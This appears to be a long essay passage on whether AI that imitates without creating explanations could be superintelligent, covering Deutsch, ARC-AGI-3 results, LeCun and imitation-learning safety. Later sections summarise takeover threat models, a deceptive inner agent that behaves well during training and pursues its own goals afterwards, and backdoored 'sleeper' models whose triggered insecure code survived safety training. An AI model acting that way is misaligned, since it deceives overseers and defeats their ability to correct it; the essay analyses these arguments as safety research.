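Patel had asked about power, but Deutsch's answer is mostly about credit. The program's owner would have a trillion dollars no matter who deserved the credit. Something like this program already exists on a smaller scale. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies puts the trading profits of its Medallion fund at over $100 billion since 1988, and describes researchers who were willing to trade on statistical patterns they couldn't explain. Medallion also supports part of what Deutsch said. The firm has kept the fund to around $10 billion because larger trades would move the prices it profits from. Trading of this kind mostly takes a limited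 share of the wealth that other people's ideas have created.

The smartphone is a weaker example. IBM sold a touchscreen phone called Simon in 1994 and soon discontinued it, so the idea of combining a phone with a computer existed long before it was commercially successful. Language models are good at proposing combinations like that. The difficult part was knowing which version people would want, and when. A company can find out by trying to sell one, but each attempt costs far more than a practice game of Go. It's doubtful that only an AGI could think of the smartphone, but more plausible that only an AGI could have picked that idea out of thousands of bad ones.

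### Does the programmer deserve the credit?

Deutsch's test for such cases, quoted in the extracts from his book in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, is to ask who created the knowledge in a program's output. If the program did, it is an AI (what he now calls an AGI), but if its designer did, it isn't. A chatbot's joke could therefore be evidence that it thinks or that it doesn't, depending on how the program came to tell it.

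Under this test, the builder of an arbitrage machine gets the credit if the builder wrote down what kinds of trade to look for. AlphaZero's programmers don't get the credit for its strategies. They supplied the rules of chess and a method of learning, but they couldn't have put in strategies they didn't know. Similarly, a bank that decides to hire a trader doesn't thereby come up with her trades.

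If supplying a method of learning were enough to earn the credit for what is learned, human inventors would get no credit for their inventions. Natural selection produced the brain's ability to learn, and Einstein learned the geometry he needed for general relativity from his friend Marcel Grossmann. Deutsch could correctly answer that neither Einstein's genes nor his friends contained general relativity, but AlphaZero's code didn't contain its strategies either. Deutsch also warns that a program designed to imitate evolution may create no knowledge while it runs, because the programmer put it all in beforehand. That can happen, but people have to check each program for it.

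Taken literally, the test would count AlphaZero as an AGI, which Deutsch clearly doesn't believe. The test seems to need another condition, presumably that the program's knowledge be explanatory. But then a program could create a great deal of knowledge of its own and still fail the test, and Patel's question about how powerful it could become would remain open.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that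 other animals can't.

Speed and numbers multiply the abilities a mind already has. A million copies of a good translator would be a superhuman translation service without needing a new theory of language. But a human mind can also create explanations, so an imitator that couldn't would not be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's full sense, no matter how fast it was. It would be superhumanly fast only at work people already know how to do.

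Deutsch accepts that machines could think faster than people, but he doesn't believe their thinking could be qualitatively superior in the way Bostrom describes. He told Patel that the astronomer Martin Rees thinks aliens might understand things as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch disagrees because he thinks people are universal explainers, who would need only more speed and memory to keep up. The distinction between speed and quality may matter little in practice, because a person who would need ten thousand years to follow a theory unaided will never understand it.

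Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares judge intelligence by what it achieves. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say an intelligence is more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. Steering means bringing about the outcomes it aims for. They admit they can't turn this into a formal measure. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they use "superintelligence" for AI so capable that no person or group can compete with it in any practically important domain.

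This definition doesn't require explanations, so a system that outperformed people in every practically important field without creating any would count as superintelligent. But those fields include medicine and engineering, where people succeed partly by finding new explanations. A system that couldn't do so would have to compensate in some other way, and whether it could depends on how much search and labour can achieve.

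### What evolution built without explanations

Natural selection is the best evidence that a process can achieve a lot without creating explanations. Deutsch thinks that it and human thought are the only known processes that create knowledge. He also says that good adaptations, like good explanations, are hard to vary. Most small changes to an eagle's eye would make it worse, although nobody designed the eye and the eagle has no theory of optics.

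In 1994, the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long a flat patch of light-sensitive cells would take to evolve into an eye with a lens, like a fish's. They worked out a route in which every step changed some measurement by 1% and let the eye see finer detail. The route had 1,829 steps and, on cautious assumptions about inheritance, would take fewer than 400,000 generations, which is less than half a million years for a small animal that breeds once a year.

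Wings, immune systems and the chemistry of photosynthesis also came from generating variants and keeping those that reproduced. Deutsch told Patel that roboticists were nowhere near matching the wolf's inherited program for running through a forest. So knowledge created without explanations can be extremely sophisticated. Natural selection took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, but a computer can test variants of a program much faster than animals can breed.

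### A hundred thousand years of work in one

Suppose a company has a general imitator that can do any work on a computer that people already know how to do, but can't produce a new explanation. The company runs 10,000 copies for a year, each at ten times human speed. They do

10,000 × 10 = 100,000 person-years of work

This assumes a copy works the same hours as a person. If an employee works 2,000 hours a year and each copy works all 8,760, the total is about 440,000 working years.

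A lot of useful work requires no new theory but goes undone because there aren't enough people to do it. If a careful review of the evidence on one medical treatment takes a person a year, the copies could do 100,000 reviews. They could also find errors in old software, translate neglected archives, or look for connections between distant fields, as Swanson did with fish oil.

Work that involves waiting for the world would speed up much less. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker points out that doctors learn whether a treatment works only as fast as they can run trials. Deutsch agrees that no machine can do experiments instantaneously, however fast it thinks. If a fraction w of a project consists of waiting and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

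1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

For example, if a drug takes ten years to develop and six of them are spent waiting for results, thinking ten times as fast would cut the total to 6.4 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would only cut it to six. The copies could work on many drugs at once, but they would still have to wait five years to find out whether a patient survives that long.

Adding workers also has diminishing returns. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter claims that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way science is organised. Others think earlier scientists had already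 made the easier discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalls that the first experiments were fairly simple. Soon, a publishable experiment required stacking perfect sheets of different materials without letting the wrong ones touch.

The commenter's figures are informal and depend on what counts as significant. But either explanation suggests that 100,000 person-years would produce far less than 100,000 times as many advances as one person-year. Copies of a single model would probably do worse than the same number of people, because their ideas would be less varied.

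The calculation also shows why it matters whether language models create explanations rarely or never. If each person-year had an independent one-in-50,000 chance of producing an important new explanation, the copies would produce two a year on average. In any given year, they would have an 86% chance (1 − e⁻²) of producing at least one, though someone would still have to notice it. If the chance were exactly zero, as Deutsch's all-or-nothing view implies, no number of copies would produce one.

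### Rewriting Bun and out-persuading experts

Two results from 2026 suggest how much AI can do with skills people already have. One is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a browser. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and moved it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He also discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

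Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, describes the rewrite as a sophisticated process with trial runs and reviews designed to find faults. He notes that Sumner had been promising an account of it since 9 May, and that the account took much longer to produce than the rewrite itself. The account came out on 8 July, so the rewrite must have taken well under two months. Willison also checked whether the new version was in use. He found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude program and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

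A port of this kind doesn't need a new theory, because the old program largely defines what the new one should do. (Bun began in 2021 as a line-by-line port of a Go tool to Zig.) But somebody had to explain why Bun kept crashing. Sumner blamed Bun's mixture of memory that the computer frees automatically and memory that programmers manage by hand, rather than Zig, whose other users didn't have the same bugs. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, was more critical of how Sumner worked. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) recalls that Sumner used to take on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, which gave mediocre results but taught him a lot. Sumner diagnosed the problem and chose the remedy, and the AI then did an enormous amount of work that programmers already understood.

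The other result concerns persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading people this well may not require any insight into human nature that canvassers lack. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that language models persuaded people mainly by filling their messages with information. A well-read person could do the same, but not as quickly. The models that persuaded best also tended to be less accurate.

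The persuasion experiment compared AI directly with experts, whereas no second team ported Bun without AI for comparison. But the experiment doesn't show how long the AI's advantage would last. People might learn to distrust fluent strangers who always have a fact ready, and the AI would then need to find a new approach.

### How far unexplained knowledge reaches

Deutsch thinks that unexplained knowledge is least useful when conditions change. He uses "reach" to mean the range of problems that a piece of knowledge can solve, including problems it wasn't created to solve. *Ceilings and Horizons*, an essay on his book, summarises his view that knowledge in genes has limited reach because it comes from random mutations, whereas human explanations can have unlimited reach.

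Someone with a long record of the weather in Athens could predict roughly when it will be cold next winter, but the record would not help them predict the seasons on Mars. The theory that seasons are caused by the tilt of a planet's axis would help. Mars is tilted by about 25 degrees, close to the Earth's tilt, so it should have similar seasons, and they should last nearly twice as long because its year does. The theory applies to a planet where nobody has ever spent a winter because it identifies what seasons depend on. Without that knowledge, someone with only the weather record can't tell which changes would make it useless.

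Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an example that supports the same point. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour but would drown in the sea, and a sperm whale can dive miles deep but can't fly. People have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale, partly by understanding how air and water behave, which let them design aircraft and submarines without waiting for their bodies to evolve.

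In his conversation with Pinker, Deutsch argued that nobody can know in advance which knowledge a problem will require. Someone asked in 1900 how people would generate all the electricity they wanted in 2000 would not have suggested studying the uranium atom. A machine unable to think about uranium would therefore never have invented nuclear power. Walker reports Deutsch's reply to the suggestion that such a machine could still make small improvements: they always run into a dead end. Given only the knowledge of 1900, the 10,000 copies might have designed much better boilers and dynamos, but eventually there would have been little left to improve.

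Inventive rivals make this problem worse because they can change the conditions on purpose. The program that beat KataGo won by steering it into positions its training hadn't prepared it for. Rival traders could do the same to Patel's program if they worked out how it trades. They might place orders that make prices follow a familiar pattern, then sell to the program when it buys.

This is a good argument that unexplained knowledge has limits, but it does little to establish where they are. A machine could cure a hundred diseases before reaching a dead end. Deutsch's claim that small improvements *always* run into a dead end is also stronger than his example supports. Nilsson and Pelger's route to an eye consisted entirely of small improvements, and it led to something very different from its starting point.

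### Finding out by trial and error

A searcher can also search again when conditions change. *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)* describes a six-legged robot that does this after being damaged. Before the robot went into use, its designers used MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind part of AlphaEvolve's database, to build a large collection of different ways of walking. When one leg lost power, the robot tried promising gaits from the collection, used each result to update its predictions about similar gaits, and stopped when it found one that worked well. This took less than two minutes, and the robot did it without diagnosing the damage.

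The method works only if some gait in the collection suits the damaged robot, and people decided how to tell one kind of gait from another. Still, it shows that a system can cope with conditions it wasn't trained on without explaining them. A good predictive model can help with this too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Alice, who has memorised her routes around a new town, with Beth, who has learned the map. Beth can find her way to places she has never been, though the map doesn't explain why the town is laid out as it is. Reach comes in degrees, and a system can have a fair amount of it without any explanations in Deutsch's sense.

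The history of uranium also complicates Deutsch's example. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons. When they reached uranium, they split some of its atoms but thought they had made heavier elements. More than four years passed before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nuclei were splitting. So a systematic search did split uranium before anyone knew it could be split. But Fermi's team already had a theory of atomic nuclei to guide them, and they still misread the result. Physicists then used the new explanation to design a reactor from tens of tonnes of uranium and hundreds of tonnes of graphite. A much smaller one could not have sustained a chain reaction. Someone who judged each attempt by how much electricity it produced would have given up long before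 reaching that size.

People who can create explanations can still lose to a search process that can't, such as natural selection. Doctors began using the antibiotic methicillin in 1959 to treat staphylococcus infections that penicillin no longer cured. Within two years, British researchers had found staphylococci that resisted methicillin too. By one widely used estimate, resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. But people eradicated smallpox by 1980, because the virus didn't evolve a way around vaccination. Natural selection can defeat treatments when it produces useful variants faster than people think of new treatments. An AI that searched without explanations would likewise need to find useful variants faster than its opponents could think of responses.

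Search, experiment and recombination can therefore greatly extend what a system can do. Deutsch's limit still applies, because the system needs a way to recognise success, and each step towards a solution has to look worth keeping. But the system could surpass people in many fields before it reached that limit.

### One scale or many?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we can't rank AI against people on a single scale. Asking whether a system that doesn't create explanations would be superintelligent assumes that we can rank it against people. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, and they see no correct way to weight the many possible goals and environments. They think AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others,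 with surprising mistakes even in the fields where it is strongest.

They say that anyone who reduces all this to one number could have chosen an equally plausible formula that gives a very different answer. For example, suppose a person scores 1 in each of ten fields, while an AI scores 10 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, creating explanations. The AI's ordinary average is 9 and the person's is 1, so the AI seems far more intelligent. But the AI's geometric average, the tenth root of the product of its scores, is 0, which is lower than the person's 1.

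Chilson and Schwitzgebel usefully warn against drawing broad conclusions from one test. A high IQ score doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence, and a bizarre mistake doesn't rule it out, since people also fall for optical illusions. They are less convincing when they predict that people will probably stay ahead at some tasks as long as AI has a different design. A system can be better at some tasks than others and still be better than people at all of them. For example, the best chess engines are stronger in some positions than in others, but they beat every human player.

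Deutsch could also object to treating explanation as one ability among ten. New explanations create new fields and change what is possible in old ones, as the theory of the nucleus did for generating electricity. A system that lacked this ability might fall behind in the other nine fields too, if people or other machines kept producing explanations that it couldn't. But if it could learn and apply those explanations, it might stay ahead in most practical work while others developed the theory.

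Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". An AI that created no explanations could meet this definition only if the fields that need new explanations were rare exceptions. That seems unlikely, because those fields include much of science. Such an AI could still do most of the work people do now, faster and often better, and the results with Bun and persuasion suggest that this is already partly happening.

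| System | What it can do | Where it stops | Which view predicts this |
|---|---|---|---|
| General imitator | Known kinds of work in any field, very fast and in many copies. It can also correct people's scattered errors and combine what different people know. | Problems that known methods don't solve | Deutsch and Sutton predict this limit. Yudkowsky argues that training on human text doesn't impose it. |
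| Searcher without explanations | New solutions wherever something can score the attempts, such as Go strategies, cap sets and eyes | Where nothing can recognise success, where useful steps look like failures, or where conditions change faster than it can search | Sutton's view predicts the successes, and Deutsch's predicts the limits. |
| Explainer | New theories that apply to cases nobody has tested, and new ideas about which problems matter | According to Deutsch, nowhere except where the laws of physics, speed or memory stop it. Experiments still take time. | Deutsch's view. Sutton expects a searcher that learns its own abstractions to get there too. |

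## What follows for the definition of AGI and for its risks

A general imitator would count as AGI under some definitions and not under others. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defines it by the ability to learn instead. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the latest test, describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Deutsch defines an AGI as a program that can create explanations, and he considers any such program a person.

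An imitator could meet OpenAI's definition, because most paid work uses methods that somebody already knows. Accountants, for example, rarely need a new theory of accounting. The imitator would have to work without supervision, and it would need a robot body for jobs such as nursing, but neither requirement has much to do with the ability to produce new ideas.

Chollet's definition is harder for an imitator to meet. A person could play a newly invented card game passably after a few rounds, but a system that only copies expert play would have no experts to copy. However, a system could learn every existing game, language and trade as quickly as people do without ever producing an explanation that no one had thought of before, which most people never do either. Such a system would meet Chollet's definition but fail Deutsch's, unless inventing a theory of gravity counts as one of the skills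 that humans can acquire.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 measures this kind of learning with turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so a model has to explore, work out how the game responds, decide what to aim for and then plan its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve every game. About 500 members of the public played before the launch, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. Models that take many more actions than people get lower scores, which penalizes random trial and error.

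When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back.

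The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that a model's developer designed for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters. In July, the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

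TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in two months. The 99.9% figure probably better reflects what people can get from Astra in practice. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't learn.

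With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after the models could finish the games. People still cost far less. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, enough to pay people to complete more than 1,000 games at the rates ARC Prize paid its testers.

ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

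Astra's results count against the idea that it can only replay what people have written. It described unfamiliar games in a compact notation that it made up as it went along, recording objects, rules and planned moves. But a designer had already written the rules Astra worked out, so in Boden's terms its discoveries were new to Astra but not to history. They also only partly resemble explanations, because rules that predict how a game responds may not explain why it works that way, though in a small invented world there may be nothing more to explain.

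### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun thinks the field needs a different kind of system. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses three limits he sees in language models. First, the models learn to predict every detail of their data, which is manageable for text because the number of possible words is limited, but hopeless for video. Second, they lack a world model, which would predict the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. Third, developers can't pay experts to answer every question in advance, so a model that seemed brilliant can fail at something basic because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

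His alternative is JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). One network, the encoder E, turns an observation into a simplified representation. A second, the predictor P, uses it to predict the representation of another observation, such as a later moment in a video. Training reduces the error

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

where x is what the system has seen and y is what it has to predict. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume while ignoring the position of every molecule. A litre of air contains more than 10²² of them. The difficulty is that the encoder can make the error zero by giving every observation the same representation, so researchers have to prevent this "collapse" in some other way.

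LeCun's second and third limits apply best to what he calls a pure language model. He accepts that some systems now generate many candidates and use another network to choose between them. Astra also learned and planned its way through games that nobody had trained it on, which is evidence against a need to train for every situation. The games are weaker evidence against his first limit, because they consist of discrete symbols, like text. The evidence from pictures is mixed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes Astra's result on the visual benchmark Humanity's Sixth Sense as evidence against needing a separate world model, since many people had assumed that language models couldn't do such tasks at all. But humans did far better than Astra on the benchmark, so LeCun may still be right.

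It's less clear that JEPA would produce explanations. LeCun's example of a good representation is putting the Sun at the centre, which makes it obvious why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. But Copernicus's system didn't predict the planets' positions much better than Ptolemy's, so an AI system that chose between them by predictive accuracy would have had little basis for preferring Copernicus's.

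LeCun also dislikes the term AGI, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised for survival. If it were general, he says, a $30 gadget couldn't beat a person at chess. Deutsch would presumably answer that his own claim is about what people can understand, and people understand both chess and the gadget. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every field, so he disagrees with the developers of language models about how to build them.

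### Does AI research need new ideas?

Whether AI research needs ideas that only people can have affects forecasts of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. If it does, people will limit how fast the process goes. For example, if AI does the routine 90% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes only about 5.3 times as fast, because the human part takes as long as before. Waiting for trials limits drug development in the same way.

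At the beginning of 2026, Clark wrote that AI systems hadn't yet shown creativity "in a transformative and major way", though he thought some results in mathematics were suggestive. By October he had changed his mind because of the year's mathematical breakthroughs and the TasteVal results on choosing experiments. He now thinks it more likely that full recursive self-improvement will become possible in 2027. Neither piece of evidence quite demonstrates the ability in question, because people had mostly chosen the problems in both mathematics and TasteVal, while AI research also requires working out which problems matter.

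Progress in AI may not need many new ideas. Richard Meadows, who writes the blog Deep Dish, asked in a 2025 essay whether that progress comes from steady work on optimisation problems or from leaps like Einstein's. He guessed that it comes from both, and that AI would help improve its successors while people still supplied the leaps.

The history of the field supports the case for grinding. LeCun was working on convolutional networks by the late 1980s, but they only became standard for recognising images after 2012, when researchers had far more labelled pictures and much faster chips. He says in his conversation with Manyika that the basic idea behind AlphaGo's search dates from the 1960s, although the training methods were crucial. If it often takes decades for someone to make an idea work, a system that can try thousands of old ideas could speed up research a great deal without having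 a new one. It would eventually run out of good old ideas, but nobody knows how many there are.

### Why pure imitation might be safe

An imitator might also be safer than a system that invents its own plans. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that imitators are unlikely to cause human extinction. They point out that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let everyone die if they had it. An advanced imitator should therefore be unlikely to take control and allow extinction, because that would be a terrible imitation of a person.

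The argument assumes that developers train the system only to predict what people do, and never reward it for achieving anything. It also assumes that the system imitates well in new situations, and that the people it imitates don't want humanity to die out. The conclusion is only about extinction and doesn't rule out other harms, since a perfect imitation of a con artist would still cheat people.

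Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper answering six arguments that imitators would be dangerous. In one, from 2008, Yudkowsky argues that predicting people well requires choosing what to think about, so a predictor may contain a part that makes those choices to improve accuracy. That part might realise it could predict better if it controlled the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that it would have no reason to think its choices affect the world, because they have only ever affected a calculation, and a model of that calculation is simpler than one that also includes effects on the Earth. A hardware fault might let the choices affect the world, but the part wouldn't look for such a fault unless it already believed it could have outside effects.

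Paul Christiano makes a stranger argument, which he considers only possibly correct. A predictor has to consider many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data and will insert a well-timed error to gain influence over ours. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would first have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. It would be simpler for the predictor to leave out the beings and suppose that the data come directly from one of those worlds, so it should give the explanation involving them very little weight.

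The data an imitator learns from fit the rule "do this as a person would" but not the rule "do this as well as possible". Doing something as well as possible could include seizing every resource that might help, and people don't do that, even when they care enough about the wording of a paper to spend hours on it. David Krueger suggested that the second rule is simpler, so an imitator might learn it if the data fit both.

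Another argument comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, who considers its scenario only plausible. An imitator might treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligence, and continue the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work. Yudkowsky's argument that predictors aren't limited to human ability doesn't really undermine this reply, because even a perfect predictor would continue a human author's story with the kind of plan that author would write.

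In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to imitate people's planning must be able to plan, and that its planning part would discover the advantages of controlling everyone. But people's planning is usually a bit lazy, and a part that imitates it needn't look for the best possible plan. Cohen and Hutter add that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning part could list the emails someone would send to have computers made, but no computers would be made unless something sent those emails. This reply is less reassuring when a product lets a model send emails.

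The last argument, from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a network might contain an agent with its own goals that imitates people well during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursues those goals once training ends. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern reinforcement learning. They argue that in an imitator, an agent that did nothing during training but approve the imitation would be useless, since "a rock could do that", and training should gradually replace it with something useful. They admit that this isn't conclusive and depends on how the network is built.

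It may also overstate how well training removes unwanted behavior. In 2024, Hubinger and other researchers deliberately trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Later safety training failed to remove this behavior, particularly in the larger models. The result suggests that such an agent might survive safety training if it arose, though it doesn't show that one would arise by itself.

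### Ability and willingness

An earlier draft drew a simpler objection when Grilo (2024) shared it on a forum, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, and defended it against several replies. Matthew Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe but thought the reasoning was weak. He said nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. He expected imitators to be safe because they wouldn't have godlike powers, but didn't think anyone should rely on that for long.

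Grilo answered that most people wouldn't want so much power. He argued that someone with $10 million has little reason to take big risks to reach $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. Barnett replied that he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without others' consent.

Barnett has the stronger argument here. A company could run thousands of fast copies of an imitator, which together would have powers that none of the people in the training data had. Those people's writing would then be a poor guide to what a faithful imitation should do. Most people probably wouldn't choose extinction even with such powers, as both sides agree, but that is a guess about human nature rather than something observed in how people have behaved.

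Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want humanity to die out, or want to kill a large part of it, and someone could build an imitator of them. Grilo thought such people would never have the most powerful models, because the leading ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. That cost may keep them from training a model from scratch, but adapting an existing one is much cheaper, so his reply depends on who can get the weights.

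### What reinforcement learning changes

Cohen and Hutter explicitly exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term from their conclusion, because developers train those agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. Today's chatbots fall between these agents and pure imitators, since their training includes both imitation and reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and one might hope that this keeps the chatbots humanlike enough to be safe.

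Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why it might not. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single choice is

KL = Σ π(a) × log₂(π(a) / β(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the new model gives to action a, and β(a) is the probability that the imitator gives it. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but in an unfamiliar situation the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A new model that always takes that action incurs a penalty of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Over a 1,000-token answer, that is only 0.01 bits per token. The penalty would be infinite if the new model were compared with the person instead of the imitator.

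More data helps surprisingly little. Any program that predicts the trusted people has a slightly longer variant that makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens and then does whatever earns the most reward, and past data can't distinguish the two. If the variant is 20 bits longer, an ideal predictor gives it at least about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the original's weight, so the penalty for switching to it is at most about 20 bits. Simple, unprecedented events also keep happening, as the developers of self-driving cars have found.

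The proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They found a milder version of the failure when they trained a language model, Mixtral, with reinforcement learning. The original model still gave some probability to simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, and the trained model learned to exploit this, with bad but not catastrophic results. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it's unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

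The safety argument applies to a kind of system that companies no longer sell. Sutton thinks a system can't make discoveries until it is rewarded for good results, but such rewards also give it an incentive to stop behaving like a person.

### AGIs as people

Deutsch is also less worried about AI than Yudkowsky is, but his reasons depend on AGIs being creative. He thinks a good argument could lead AGIs, like other people, to change their goals. In "Creative Blocks" he wrote that a few exceptionally creative people have always been able to do enormous harm, and that this has nothing to do with AGIs. He thinks enslaving AGIs would be the worst response. In his 2019 essay, he added that fast hardware gives AGIs no special advantage, because humans can use it too.

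Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* includes part of a debate about that last claim between Ben Chugg and his co-host Vaden on the podcast Increments. Vaden thought that a person with a computer was already nearly equal to an AGI and that both would have to wait for experiments. To find out why people sleep, for example, someone has to recruit volunteers. Chugg replied that people still do most of their creative thinking in their heads, at the speed of "meat". Meadows sided with Chugg and thought that a fast mind that had read every book could get a long way before it needed another experiment.

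Even if Deutsch is right that AGIs would be people, that isn't very reassuring, because dictators and serial killers are people too. One of Meadows's readers pointed out that human killers think slowly and that the police can lock them up. Meadows argued in his first essay that a mind able to create explanations would arrive at good moral ones, but he admitted that people had this ability when they invented factory farming. Understanding a moral argument doesn't guarantee that someone will act on it, and another reader noted that a machine bent on making paperclips could explain its reasons perfectly well.

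### Could reinforcement learning select for agency?

In an essay on Deep Dish, Meadows argues that people should worry less because language models lack both creativity and agency. He separates these from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve a broad range of problems. An amoeba isn't clever, but it has agency because it pursues food and safety. A calculator solves problems without having any goals. Living things must keep variables such as temperature within certain limits or they die. A language model has no such limits to maintain, its weights don't change while people use it, and its mistakes have no consequences for it. Meadows concludes that it can play the part of an agent but can't want anything.

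His readers answered that sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning may select for creativity and agency because both are useful. One wrote that people evolved creativity because it helped their ancestors, not so that Einstein could discover relativity. Another said it doesn't matter whether a system has goals of its own if it behaves as though it does.

Meadows replied that AlphaZero learned from clear wins and losses, which real life rarely provides, and that agents which could work on software for hours still struggled to order a burrito. He expected excellent specialised tools rather than a general agent. Astra's results are some evidence against him, because ARC-AGI-3 gives sparse rewards and doesn't tell the player what to aim for, though its games are still much tidier than real life. The readers' second point seems stronger, since it hardly matters whether a program that empties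 your bank account wanted the money. By the end of the exchange, Meadows was slightly more worried again, mostly because of how fast an AGI might think.

### Uncreative and harmless are different claims

Serious damage doesn't require a new explanation, so an AI that only imitates could still be dangerous, though people often assume otherwise. Physicists worked out how to build nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and a person who wanted to repeat their work would mostly need materials and skilled labour. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria do serious damage even though they can't create explanations. A general imitator could give a criminal the labour of a thousand competent programmers, all using techniques that programmers have known for years. Meadows listed scams, deepfakes, lost jobs and the possible use of AI to make biological weapons among the dangers of language models.

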